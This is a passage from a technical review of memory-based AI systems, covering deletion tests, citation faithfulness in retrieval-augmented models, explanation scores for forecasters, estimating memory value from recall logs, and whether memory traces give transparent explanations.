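Suppose a forecaster stores memory A, with a value of +4, at step 10. At step 20 it recalls A, averages it with a new reading of +2, and stores the result, +3, as memory B. At step 30 it recalls only B and forecasts +3. Masking A at step 30 has no effect because the forecaster doesn't read it. If we delete A at step 10 and rerun everything, the forecaster stores +2 at step 20 and forecasts +2 at step 30, so the deletion effect is 1.

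Both results are correct. Masking one read measures the memory's direct effect on that prediction, while rerunning the history also includes the memory's effect on what the system wrote and recalled afterwards. Someone who asks a company to delete private information probably cares about the total effect, because B still contains part of A.

In CLA, masking the January 2007 memory in one forecast would not change the other stored models. But rerunning the simulation without that memory would change CLA's past errors and therefore its learned threshold, so CLA might store different models from then on. In the pool of forecasters that Zhan and colleagues built, deleting an early forecaster would also remove the starting point for any later copies of it.

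CLA can be rerun because historical share prices don't react to simulated trades, but rerunning an agent that talks to people is much harder. If deleting a memory changes what the agent writes at step 20, the user might have replied differently, and the log contains only the reply to the original message. Random choices can also make two reruns of an unchanged history differ, so an investigator needs several reruns with the memory and several without it to separate the memory's effect from random variation.

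### Correct citations and faithful ones

Some systems cite their sources, and readers may treat these citations as a recall trace. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement.

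Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model may have taken the answer from a retrieved document, or already had the answer and then searched for a document that matched it. The citation is the same in both cases. They call the second case post-rationalization, and report that it affected up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiment.

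Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and a better control. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one of those sentences into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

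The citation moved in 14.0 and 14.8 per cent of cases on two Wikipedia-based question sets, 9.1 per cent on a third, and 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the input would have been identical to the original, so none of these citations would have moved.

The control mattered more in another version of the test, which planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage 100 per cent of the time, because the experimenters had selected passages it already cited. With the planted words, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 per cent of the time, which could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization without the control.

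Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful overall. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible.

These results show that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but not that the model ignored the article about Ledger when it produced the answer. A citation that stays in place could still be unfaithful. Testing whether a citation is faithful would require removing the cited article and checking whether the answer changed.

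### When forecasters explain themselves

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, tested forecasters with built-in explanations. These explanations concern parts of the current input, not stored memories, but the same test could apply to either. It takes the $k$ parts that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the forecast moves when they are deleted, and how far it moves when only they remain:

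$$\text{score} = \frac{D(\text{delete top } k) - D(\text{keep only top } k)}{D(\text{delete everything})}$$

$D$ is the size of the change in the forecast. A good short explanation should score close to 1, because deleting its top parts should change the forecast a lot and keeping only those parts should change it very little. In the test, $k$ was about 14 to 20 per cent of the input, depending on the dataset.

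| Forecaster | Hourly transformer data | 15-minute transformer data | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |
| PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |

On the hourly data, keeping only the Temporal Fusion Transformer's top-ranked inputs changed its forecast more than twice as much as deleting all the inputs. This is strong evidence against using its attention and variable-selection weights as a short explanation of the forecast.

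The scores for PatchDecomp and DLinear are harder to interpret, because both split their forecasts exactly into contributions from parts of the input. Suppose a forecast is the sum of ten equal contributions. Deleting any two changes it by 20 per cent, and keeping only those two changes it by 80 per cent, so a perfectly accurate explanation scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Zheng and colleagues attribute DLinear's lower scores to influence spread across the whole input. The test therefore measures both whether the explanation is accurate and whether a few parts of the input are enough to reproduce the forecast. This may be why PatchDecomp scored badly on it, although Tomioka and Yoshimura found that replacing the patches PatchDecomp ranked highest changed the forecast more than replacing random ones.

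Zheng and colleagues designed IB-Forecast themselves, and it had some advantages in the test. It removes the level, scale and usual seasonal pattern from the input, then uses gates to select a few of the remaining deviations. A closed gate replaces a deviation with zero, which in effect assumes that the series followed its usual pattern. The test deletes inputs from IB-Forecast in the same way, so it measures influence with an operation used throughout the network's training. The level, scale and seasonal pattern stay in place during the test, so the score doesn't measure how much they contribute to the forecast.

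Zheng and colleagues did not score ProtoTS, which explains its forecasts by comparing the input with learned prototypes, because these comparisons don't rank parts of the input. An investigator could instead run such a system without the $k$ prototypes that have the highest recall weights, and then with only those $k$.

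## Can a log of past recalls show what each memory is worth?

Deletion tests and Shapley values explain one output at a time, and they usually require rerunning the model without some of its memories. Someone who maintains an agent's store wants to know whether each memory helps on average over all the agent's tasks. A working agent already logs which memories it recalled in each episode (one task, from query to outcome) and whether it succeeded. That log looks like the right evidence for calculating each memory's value, which here means the memory's average effect on the outcome, not the content it returns.

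### Why averaging the outcomes fails

The simplest method scores each memory by the average outcome of the episodes that recalled it. Many agents keep a running version of this average. After an episode with reward $r$, the system updates the score $Q_i$ of every memory it recalled:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(r - Q_i)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the score changes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, split the expected error of a plain average $\hat{Q}_i$ into two parts:

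$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{Q}_i - \theta_i)^2\big] = \big(v_i^0 + a_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the memory's true effect, $v_i^0$ is the average outcome without it, and $a_i$ is the bias from whatever tends to accompany it, such as useful memories or easy tasks. The variance of the outcomes is $\sigma_i^2$, and $n_i$ is the number of episodes that recalled the memory.

Suppose a certain memory has no effect on an agent's success rate, which is 70 per cent with or without it. The agent tends to recall it alongside a very useful memory, and those episodes succeed 85 per cent of the time. The useless memory's score therefore settles at 0.85, although its true effect is 0. A longer log shrinks only the last term of the formula, so it makes the score more precise without correcting this error.

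Yang, Chen and colleagues call this the memory-reward trap, because the agent may then recall the useless memory more often. When they made an agent explore neglected memories, more memories received feedback, but the agent's performance fell. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) describes an agent that scores its memories by average reward, and acknowledges that a shared outcome doesn't show what each memory contributed.

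The obvious fix is to subtract the baseline and use regression to separate the effects of memories that the agent recalled together. Whether this works depends on which combinations of memories the log contains.

### Four memories in six pairs

In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Arman Behnam treats the log as "an experiment that nobody designed" and asks which values it can determine. The simplest version of the model adds up the effects of the memories:

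$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = b + \sum_{i \in S_t} \theta_i$$

$S_t$ is the set of memories the agent recalled in episode $t$, and the baseline $b$ is the expected outcome with no memories. Because the memories don't interact in this model, the Shapley value of memory $i$ is $\theta_i$.

In Behnam's example, an agent has four memories and recalls each of the six possible pairs once. Suppose we know the exact success rate for every pair, so there is no noise. The invented numbers below show two explanations that fit equally well, even though there are six episodes and only five unknowns (a value for each memory and a baseline).

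| Explanation | Baseline | A | B | C | D | Success with A and B | Success with C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every memory helps | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| No memory helps | 0.70 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The other four pairs also have the same success rates in both rows. Every episode contains exactly two memories, so we can add any amount $s$ to each memory's value and subtract $2s$ from the baseline without changing any prediction. We therefore can't tell from the log whether the memories help or harm.

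A standard least-squares program that returns the smallest values that fit the data would give A a value of +0.21, whichever row was true. That figure comes from the program's rule of choosing the smallest values, and nothing in the output would show this.

The log does determine the differences between the values. A is worth 0.15 more than D in both rows. These differences are enough to choose the best pair if the agent will always recall two memories, and to predict the effect of deleting a memory if another takes its place. But they don't show whether the agent would do better with one memory, or with none.

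To settle that, the agent has to recall a different number of memories. With A alone, it would succeed half the time if the first row were true and 70 per cent of the time if the second were. Behnam adds one episode with a single memory and one with three, which makes all four values determinable. In the additive model, either episode alone would be enough. The values can still be very uncertain, because a single episode only succeeds or fails.

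### Why a longer log doesn't help

The same argument works for any fixed number of memories. If the agent recalls exactly $k$ every time, we can add $s$ to every memory's value and subtract $ks$ from the baseline. The log therefore cannot determine any memory's value, however many episodes it contains. When each episode either succeeds or fails and neither outcome is ever certain, Behnam proves that no estimation method can reliably converge on the true value as the log grows.

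A more realistic model allows for interactions, such as two memories that are useful only together. Interactions add unknowns but no information, so any value that the log leaves undetermined in the additive model stays undetermined. To determine every term in a model with interactions among up to $d$ memories, the log must include recalls of at least $d+1$ different sizes.

Varying the number of memories recalled isn't always enough, either. Suppose an agent answers each question three times, using the top three, top five and top eight memories from that question's ranking. The top three are recalled every time. If no question's top three are ever recalled for another question, we can raise the value of every top-three memory by $s$ and lower the baseline by $3s$ without changing any prediction.

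Another problem arises when each question has private memories. In HotpotQA, each question comes with about ten paragraphs and needs evidence from two of them. If an agent answers each question once, the log has one outcome for about ten unknown values, so it could determine at most one of them. In general, if a question has $n$ private memories and appears in $T$ episodes, at least $n - T$ values remain undetermined.

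The log can't separate the values of memories that the agent always recalls together. If E and F appear in exactly the same episodes, we can raise E's value and lower F's by the same amount without changing any episode's total, so the log can determine at most the sum of their values, not the difference between them. This is an extreme case of the memory-reward trap, in which a useless memory appears in every episode that recalls a useful one.

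Anyone can check for these problems before looking at any outcomes. In the additive model, the check needs only the number of episodes, how often the agent recalled each memory, and how often it recalled each pair together.

Behnam ran this check on 55 configurations, covering 14 standard memory and retrieval benchmarks at several recall sizes. None of the configurations determined any memory's value. Twelve of the benchmarks give each question, document or conversation its own memories. The other two share one store across all questions, but each run recalled a fixed number of memories.

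The theorem guarantees this result, because the recall size never changed within any group of memories that the agent ever recalled together. The audit also covers only benchmarks, which are built to measure accuracy rather than to value memories. An agent that recalls everything above a similarity threshold would vary its recall size, so its log might determine more values. The audit counted values, not the differences between them, so a log that failed the audit could still rank some memories against each other.

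### Changing recall to make the log informative

Behnam's method, LEDGER, does four things with a log:

1. It tests which values the log determines.
2. It estimates those values by regression and gives each one a confidence interval.
3. It merges tied memories into one unit and tries to estimate their total.
4. It reports every other value as undetermined.

LEDGER also changes what the agent recalls next. For each query, it draws a recall size of 3, 5 or 8 at random and chooses that many memories from the 20 most similar. It gives about 40 per cent of the places to the memories that the agent has recalled least often, and the rest to the most similar. With a size of 5, that means two of the least recalled and three of the most similar. The least recalled memories change from one pass to the next, so the smaller sets recalled for a question are no longer subsets of the larger ones.

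To test this, Behnam pooled the paragraphs of 300 HotpotQA questions into one store of 2,971 memories. The agent retrieved memories 24 times for each question. The table compares LEDGER with other ways of choosing memories, all with the same random sizes. The accuracy figures come from separate runs, with 1,600 questions for LEDGER and 300 for the random rules.

| Recall rule | Memories with a determined value | Change in accuracy (points) |
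|---|---|---|
| Most similar memories | 0.1% | |
| LEDGER | 79.7% | −2.6 |
| Random set in 10% of episodes | 0.1% | −3.0 |
| Random set in 30% of episodes | 98.9% | −13.3 |
| Random noise added to similarities | 98.3% | −14.0 |

The loss came from questions where ordinary recall had already found all the evidence and LEDGER displaced some of it. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points on those questions and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points on the others. On LoCoMo, where ordinary recall misses most of the evidence, LEDGER improved accuracy by 2.7 points.

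In a smaller test with 100 questions, merging tied memories also raised the determined share, from 81.5 per cent of 992 memories to 99.2 per cent of 869 units. But each merged group counts as one unit, and the values of the memories inside it remain unknown.

The 79.7 per cent figure is close to a best case, because few working agents handle the same question 24 times. On two LoCoMo conversations, LEDGER determined only 32.1 per cent of the values, compared with 19.3 per cent for ordinary recall and up to 53.2 per cent with random noise. In a further test on three of the benchmarks, the shares were 46, 13 and 8 per cent, all below the minimums that Behnam had set in advance. The loss in accuracy also doesn't include the loss from pooling the store. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about chat histories, replacing separate stores for each question with a shared one reduced accuracy by 15.7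 points.

### What a determined value assumes

LEDGER's tests on real data use the additive model. If two memories are useful only in combination, this model attributes their joint effect to something else, which can bias the estimates. The method also gives each memory one average value over all queries, although a note about train times may be essential for one question and useless for another.

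A more serious problem is that the agent chooses memories by their relevance to the query. If it tends to recall a memory for easy questions, the memory will appear valuable even if it has no effect. So even when LEDGER can mathematically determine a memory's value, it may be estimating only an association, not the memory's effect. Behnam acknowledges this and suggests adding features of the query to the regression, which would remove the part of the bias that those features capture.

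No one knows the true values in the real benchmarks, so Behnam tested the confidence intervals on artificial logs. In the additive model, all the reported intervals contained the true values in at least 97.7 per cent of logs, above the target of 95 per cent. In another artificial test, LEDGER's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values for the 31 of 40 memories it could report. Averaging the outcomes gave a correlation of 0.72 for all 40, and counting how often the agent recalled each memory gave 0.12.

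Better estimates did not lead to better decisions about which memories to keep. When the system ranked undetermined memories last and kept 30 per cent of an artificial store, it succeeded in an average of 5.5 out of 300 episodes, compared with 7.1 when it ranked memories by average outcome. It succeeded in only 6.5 when it ranked them by their true Shapley values, so the test may provide little evidence about which ranking is best. Still, a system that deletes every memory it can't assess may lose useful ones, because an undetermined value isn't necessarily low.

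### Switching memories on and off

An agent can avoid many of these problems by running a small experiment each time it makes a decision. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) does this with language models that manage investment portfolios. On each date, the agent recalls four memories, which are records of earlier decisions or lessons from them.

The averaging problem is especially bad for these agents, because the whole market affects every outcome. Suppose a memory always improves a portfolio's return by 0.2 percentage points. If the market rises by 5 per cent, the portfolio gains 5.2 per cent, and if the market falls by 5 per cent, the portfolio loses 4.8 per cent. So the memory's score depends almost entirely on when the agent recalled it. CLA's chart has the same weakness, because it credits each period's return to the memory with the most weight.

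Wu and colleagues measured how closely a memory's average outcome followed the return of an equally weighted portfolio, after costs and a penalty for risk. The rank correlations were between 0.91 and 0.97, while the correlations between the average outcome and the memory's actual effect were between −0.03 and 0.11.

MemTrial drafts each decision eight times, using every subset with an even number of memories: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. This is a fractional factorial design, which tests several factors at once without trying every combination. There are 16 subsets in all, so it halves the cost. The contribution of memory $j$ is

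$$c_j = \operatorname{mean}\{U(S): j \in S\} - \operatorname{mean}\{U(S): j \notin S\}$$

where $U(S)$ is the result of the draft that used the set $S$, after costs and the penalty for risk. Every draft faces the same market, so the shared part of the outcome cancels. The other memories also balance out. B, for example, is in two of the four drafts with A and two of the four without.

The six pairs are the same as in Behnam's example. With only these pairs, this subtraction would give A's value minus the average value of B, C and D. The drafts with no memories and with all four make it possible to determine A's own value.

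The full set of 16 drafts would give each memory's Banzhaf value, which is its average effect over all subsets of the other memories, weighted equally. With only eight drafts, the result also includes any effect that the other three memories have only in combination. Wu and colleagues estimate that this adds 13 to 17 per cent to the variance of the noise. The method also requires scoring drafts that the agent never used. This is possible for a small investor whose trades don't move prices, but not for an agent that talks to people.

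### When to trust a learned value

One date gives a very noisy measurement, so MemTrial combines results from many dates and from memories with similar content. It first subtracts the average contribution of the four memories on each date. The learned values therefore show which memories are better than the others recalled with them, not whether memory helps overall.

Before each new decision, MemTrial uses these values to predict how the four memories will rank. Once the outcome is known, it calculates the correlation between the predicted and measured contributions. It uses the values to choose a draft only when it has at least ten of these correlations and their average is significantly above zero. It then picks the draft whose memories have the highest total predicted value. Until then, it mostly holds a cautious reference portfolio, which in the tests on real markets weights every asset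 equally, within limits on risk.

The table gives results for three real benchmarks, one of them in two versions, and for PlantedMem, which combines real prices with artificial memories of known quality. Results are in per cent per month, except those for InvestorBench, which are in hundredths of a per cent per day.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Best agent that learns from experience | MemTrial | Decisions that used learned values |
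|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, full prices | 2.02 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 0% |
| PortBench, limited prices | 2.02 | 1.26 | 2.01 | 0.6% |
| InvestorBench | 10.45 | 8.93 | 10.40 | 0.3% |
| ClassAlloc | 0.623 | 0.633 | 0.613 | 14.6% |
| PlantedMem | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 33.7% |

PlantedMem shows that MemTrial can find useful memories when they exist. In its main version, three of the 12 memories are useful, three are misleading and six are neutral. At a medium strength of influence, the learned values had a correlation of 0.81 with the true quality after ten years of monthly decisions, compared with 0.08 for average outcomes. MemTrial's use of these values grew slowly, from 12 per cent of decisions in the first year to 91 per cent in the tenth. When the memories carried no useful information, it used the learned values in only 2 to 3 per cent of decisions.

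On PortBench and InvestorBench, the learned values almost never passed the test. The recalled memories detectably changed the results on about 85 per cent of InvestorBench days, but their past contributions did not predict their later ones. So a memory can influence an agent's decisions nearly every day without having a stable value that a log could be used to estimate. Removing the test and acting on the values made results on these benchmarks 4 to 12 per cent worse.

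Wu and colleagues report that MemTrial did 21.2 per cent better on average than the best agent that learns from experience, but on real markets this advantage came from holding the equally weighted portfolio. With the same fallback, the other agents came within 1 per cent of MemTrial on PortBench and InvestorBench, and did slightly better on ClassAlloc. MemTrial relied on its memories more often on ClassAlloc than on any other real benchmark. The drafts it chose there earned 0.05 percentage points a month less than the fallback would have, a difference smaller than its standard error of 0.07.

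## Is a memory trace a transparent explanation?

Philps and colleagues write that their approach "can provide transparent explanations, i.e. which memory did what and when". There is a good case for this, because a recall trace records a step the system actually took, whereas the usual way to explain a neural network's prediction is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the network. In CLA, the recall weights are the same numbers used to mix the forecasts, and an auditor who has the store, the inputs and any random draws can recalculate them. The auditor can also inspect a single memory, or remove it and rerun the forecast, which is very hard to do with information that a network has spread across its parameters.

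Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a separate model that explains another must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user can't tell which. She prefers models simple enough to follow directly, and she allows for ones that reason from similar past cases. A forecaster that averages the outcomes of three recalled weeks would fit that description well.

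But a record of what the system recalled explains a prediction only if several other things are true:

1. The reader can understand what the memory contains.
2. The reader can understand why it matched the present.
3. Nothing important reaches the output by a route that the trace leaves out.
4. The trace helps people make correct predictions about the system.

CLA is a hard case because its memories are themselves neural networks, and it may use yet another network to match them.

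### What counts as transparent

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three meanings of transparency, and CLA does differently on each.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. A network with four inputs and ten hidden units has 61 parameters, so five such networks have 305. A patient person could use these parameters to forecast one stock's return by hand. But if the recall weights come from an autoencoder, they can't be calculated by hand in a reasonable time, because they depend on data for thousands of stocks.

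A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. CLA's factor loadings and mixing rule have intuitive meanings, but the hidden units inside its memories don't.

*Algorithmic transparency* is harder to apply because writers use the term in two ways. Lipton applies it to training, where we can prove that linear regression will reach a single solution but have no such guarantee for deep networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure that produces an output, and counts nearest-neighbour matching as transparent because the procedure is clear. CLA's recall rule meets the second definition, but its networks do not meet Lipton's. Lipton advises anyone who claims a model is interpretable to choose a definition and show that the model meets it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses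 the same three categories.

Lipton classifies explanation by example separately, as something added after the prediction. Once the network has made a prediction, a typical method looks up the training examples whose representations are most similar to the input's. A memory system looks up examples first and uses them to make the prediction, so there is more reason to think its trace describes the computation.

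The transparency of a memory trace is only a claim until someone tests it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which merely convince people. They write that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and cite attention mechanisms as an example. They expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and would prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs.

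### Can a reader understand a stored network?

Each memory in CLA is a list of network parameters, and the log gives it a date. The date gives very little information about those parameters, although a reader who knows some financial history will naturally use it to guess what the memory contains. Reordering the ten hidden units of a network gives more than 3.6 million lists that look different but produce identical forecasts.

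A memory's date can also cover a great deal of data. A feed-forward memory from January 2007 comes from a network trained on four quarters. The LSTM base learner trained on all the data up to that point, so a copy from the same month isn't a memory of any particular period.

An analyst could study a stored network through its behaviour, for example by giving it invented stocks and recording how its forecasts change with each factor loading. This would be useful, but it would produce a simplified description of the network, with the weaknesses Rudin describes. Rudin suggests calling such results summaries or trends, not explanations.

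A simpler solution is to store models that people can read. Philps and colleagues mention linear regression as a possible base learner, although the 2019 tests used only neural networks. Suppose each model forecasts a stock's return from its value loading $v$, as $a_m + b_m v$. Mixing the models with shares $s_m$ gives

$$\hat{y} = \sum_m s_m a_m + \Big(\sum_m s_m b_m\Big)\,v$$

which is another linear model. Take the shares from the earlier worked example, 0.333 for the base learner, 0.417 for Memory 1 and 0.250 for Memory 2, and let their coefficients $b_m$ be 1, 4 and −2. The combined coefficient is 1.5. An analyst could see that the system currently favours cheaply priced stocks, and that it does so more than the base learner would because of Memory 1.

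Even these coefficients need careful interpretation. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether a model also includes age. A linear memory might also forecast less accurately, but it would give the reader something to understand beyond a date.

### Why did this memory match?

If CLA uses Euclidean distance, a reader can easily see which factor loadings kept the distance between two matched rows small, because the squared distance is a sum with one term for each loading. This is harder with an autoencoder, because the old data affect the distance only through what the autoencoder learned from them.

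The distance therefore measures how well an old autoencoder reconstructs today's data, which isn't quite the same as how much today resembles the past. An autoencoder trained on unusually varied data might reconstruct almost any market well, and its memory would then seem close to everything. This might make a memory from a turbulent period recur for reasons unrelated to later crises. It is only a possibility for the January 2007 memory, but the published chart comes from a run with autoencoder distances, and the 2019 paper reports no check that would rule it out. An investigator could test for this by running that memory's autoencoder on many unrelated months. If the error was always low, a low error in September 2008 would be very weak evidence that the month resembled the data behind the memory.

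The system could also keep the old data just to show readers, which would take very few extra resources. However, a reader comparing the two tables might notice a resemblance that the autoencoder had not used, so the display would be an explanation added afterwards.

Even a clear match doesn't show what the system did with the memory. Rudin makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. In one case, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so it can't explain why the classifier assigned either label. A list of recalled memories has the same problem if the system could have made the opposite forecast from the same memories.

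### A route around the prototypes

CLA does well on the requirement that nothing important bypasses the trace, at least for its forecasts, because the base learner has its own recall weight in the mixture. Other designs have less visible routes around the trace. For example, the differentiable neural computer has answered from its controller alone.

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, present a forecaster that looks safe from this problem. It stores a small set of learned prototypes, each with a typical curve, such as the electricity load on a summer day or a public holiday. An encoder network turns the current inputs into a vector, and the system compares this vector with every prototype. The forecast is

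$$\hat{Y} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the curve of prototype $i$ and $f_i$ is its recall weight, which comes from a softmax. Training also includes a penalty on spreading them evenly, so that a few prototypes do most of the work. After the first stage of training, the system can split a prototype into more detailed ones, which it mixes in the same way.

Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, tried to build on ProtoTS and describe a different formula:

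$$\hat{Y} = \sum_i f_i\,b_i\,p_i$$

The extra factor $b_i$ comes from a small network that takes the encoder's output directly as input. Peng and colleagues' published equations don't include it. Jiang and colleagues may have found it in the released code, but they don't say so.

The factor $b_i$ can carry information about the input that the recall weights would otherwise carry. In a run with 12 prototypes, Jiang and colleagues found that the average weights all stayed close to 1/12 (0.083). The same prototype had the highest weight for almost every input, but only by a small margin. A chart of the top prototype would have made the system appear to rely on one pattern, although most of the information about the current input passed through $b_i$.

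In an invented example, the curves of three prototypes give loads of 30, 20 and 10 at noon, and each prototype has a recall weight of one third on both days.

| Prototype | Load at noon | Extra factor, winter day | Contribution, winter day | Extra factor, summer day | Contribution, summer day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
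| Forecast | | | 25.0 | | 15.0 |

The recall weights are identical on the two days, but the forecast falls from 25 to 15. Adding the extra factor to the log would restore an exact split of the forecast into contributions, since they still add up. But today's resemblance to a given prototype still wouldn't fully explain that prototype's contribution, because the factor doesn't come from comparing the two.

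Jiang and colleagues observed this on their own data while developing a competing method. Peng and colleagues published a chart showing weights that clearly change with the season, the day of the week and holidays, so the problem may depend on the data or the training. When Jiang and colleagues increased the penalty on even weights enough to make a difference, accuracy fell noticeably.

Their own forecaster, ConceptTS, also has a bypass, but they measured it. ConceptTS stores no past cases. It predicts air pollution in Beijing from named conditions defined by a language model, such as whether a period is cold or calm. The bypass is a small residual channel that carries information around these conditions, and a penalty during training controls how much the system uses it. The table gives the average error in micrograms per cubic metre.

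| Penalty on the residual channel | Error of the full system | Error with the conditions alone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 | 161% |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 | 38.3% |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 | 0.5% |

Almost closing the bypass raised the full system's error by 21 per cent. To show that ConceptTS is competitive, Jiang and colleagues cite an error of 12.71, against 12.34 for the best rival at that site. This matches the error under the weakest penalty, where the system depended most on the bypass. But they ran their case studies with the bypass switched off, so the evidence for accuracy and the evidence for interpretability come from different versions of the system.

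They also replaced the system's estimates of the conditions with other values. Using the opposite of the true yes-or-no answers raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, so the forecasts clearly depended on the conditions. But using the correct answers also raised the error, to 23.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the estimates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, also distinguish "very cold" from "slightly cold". That is plausible, and if so, a reader who knows only that the condition is "cold" is missing information the forecast uses.

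### Do retrieved examples help people predict or check a model?

Some studies have tested explanations of this kind on people, though few have asked whether they help people anticipate what a system will do.

Peng and colleagues gave 24 people forecasts and explanations from ProtoTS and two other forecasters, in random order. The participants had to work out facts about the inputs, such as the season or whether the day was a holiday.

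| Forecaster | Correct answers | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTS | 77% | 73.4 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 64% | 29.7 |
| N-BEATSx | 62% | 38.7 |

The prototypes seem to have made the forecasts easier to interpret. This is also some evidence that the recall weights carried information about the input in that version of the system. But a forecast curve alone can reveal the season, and the study reports no group that had only the forecasts. The questions were also about the inputs, so the results don't show whether anyone could predict how ProtoTS would respond to a new day.

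An expert also used the prototypes to change the system. The expert knew that electricity use differs before and during the Chinese New Year holiday, so they split the prototype for that period in two. The squared error for the period fell from 0.099 to 0.090, averaged over five runs. Letting people edit the store has a practical benefit here, but the error might have fallen anyway because the model became more detailed. Splitting a different prototype would have helped test this.

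Checking whether a model is right is a different task. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested 98 people on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script meant to be unfamiliar to them. A neural network had classified 36 digits, half of them wrongly. Participants saw each digit with three examples from the class the network had chosen, and rated whether the network was correct. One group saw the nearest neighbours, the examples that the network represented most similarly to the digit. The other group saw examples more typical of the class.

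| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |
| Average distance from the digit | 4.92 | 6.87 |

The typical examples helped more, although they were further from the digit. A misread digit's nearest neighbour may be an unusual example with the same flaw, which makes the mistake look reasonable, whereas typical examples make the mismatch obvious. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the system. There was no group without examples, so we don't know how much either kind helped.

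The examples in this experiment played no part in the classification, so showing different ones did not misrepresent the process. In a memory system, replacing the memories that the system read with more typical ones might help users catch errors, but it would give them a false trace. The best list for checking an answer may differ from the most faithful record of how the system produced it, and an interface could show both as long as it labels them.

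Jacovi and Goldberg use an extreme example to explain why people's success at a task can't show that an explanation is faithful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to spot the errors, though none of the highlighted text had influenced the answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that example-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even incorrect ones.

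A more direct test is forward simulation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as giving people the input and the explanation and asking them to work out the model's decision. For CLA, analysts could study several years of traces and then predict which of two stocks the system would rank higher next, or how the ranking would change without a given memory. One group would see the real traces, another only the past forecasts, and a third traces with the memories shuffled. If the first group did no better than the third, the traces would be persuasive but would not help analysts predict the system's decisions.

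### From a memory back to its source

Text memories are much easier to read than stored networks, but it can be hard to tell where they came from. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how agents usually write them. When new messages arrive, the system retrieves related memories and shows both to a language model, which writes new memories. The system later retrieves these too, so memories come from other memories. In one run on the LoCoMo conversations, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns.

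A recall trace can identify which of those 967 memories an agent read, but the reader also needs to know whether each memory accurately reflects the conversation. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 memories from two collections, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. Each memory cited the messages it was based on. They first judged whether the cited messages supported the memory, then added as many as 12 other relevant passages from before the memory was written.

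| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Citations were not enough | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Supported by the citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Supported after adding the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

The citations gave too little support for nearly half of the memories. A wider search found support for most of these, so only their citations were incomplete, but 17 to 21 per cent of all the memories still lacked support. Language models made most of these judgements, and human reviewers agreed with them in 96 per cent of a sample. The search was limited, so it may have missed support for some memories.

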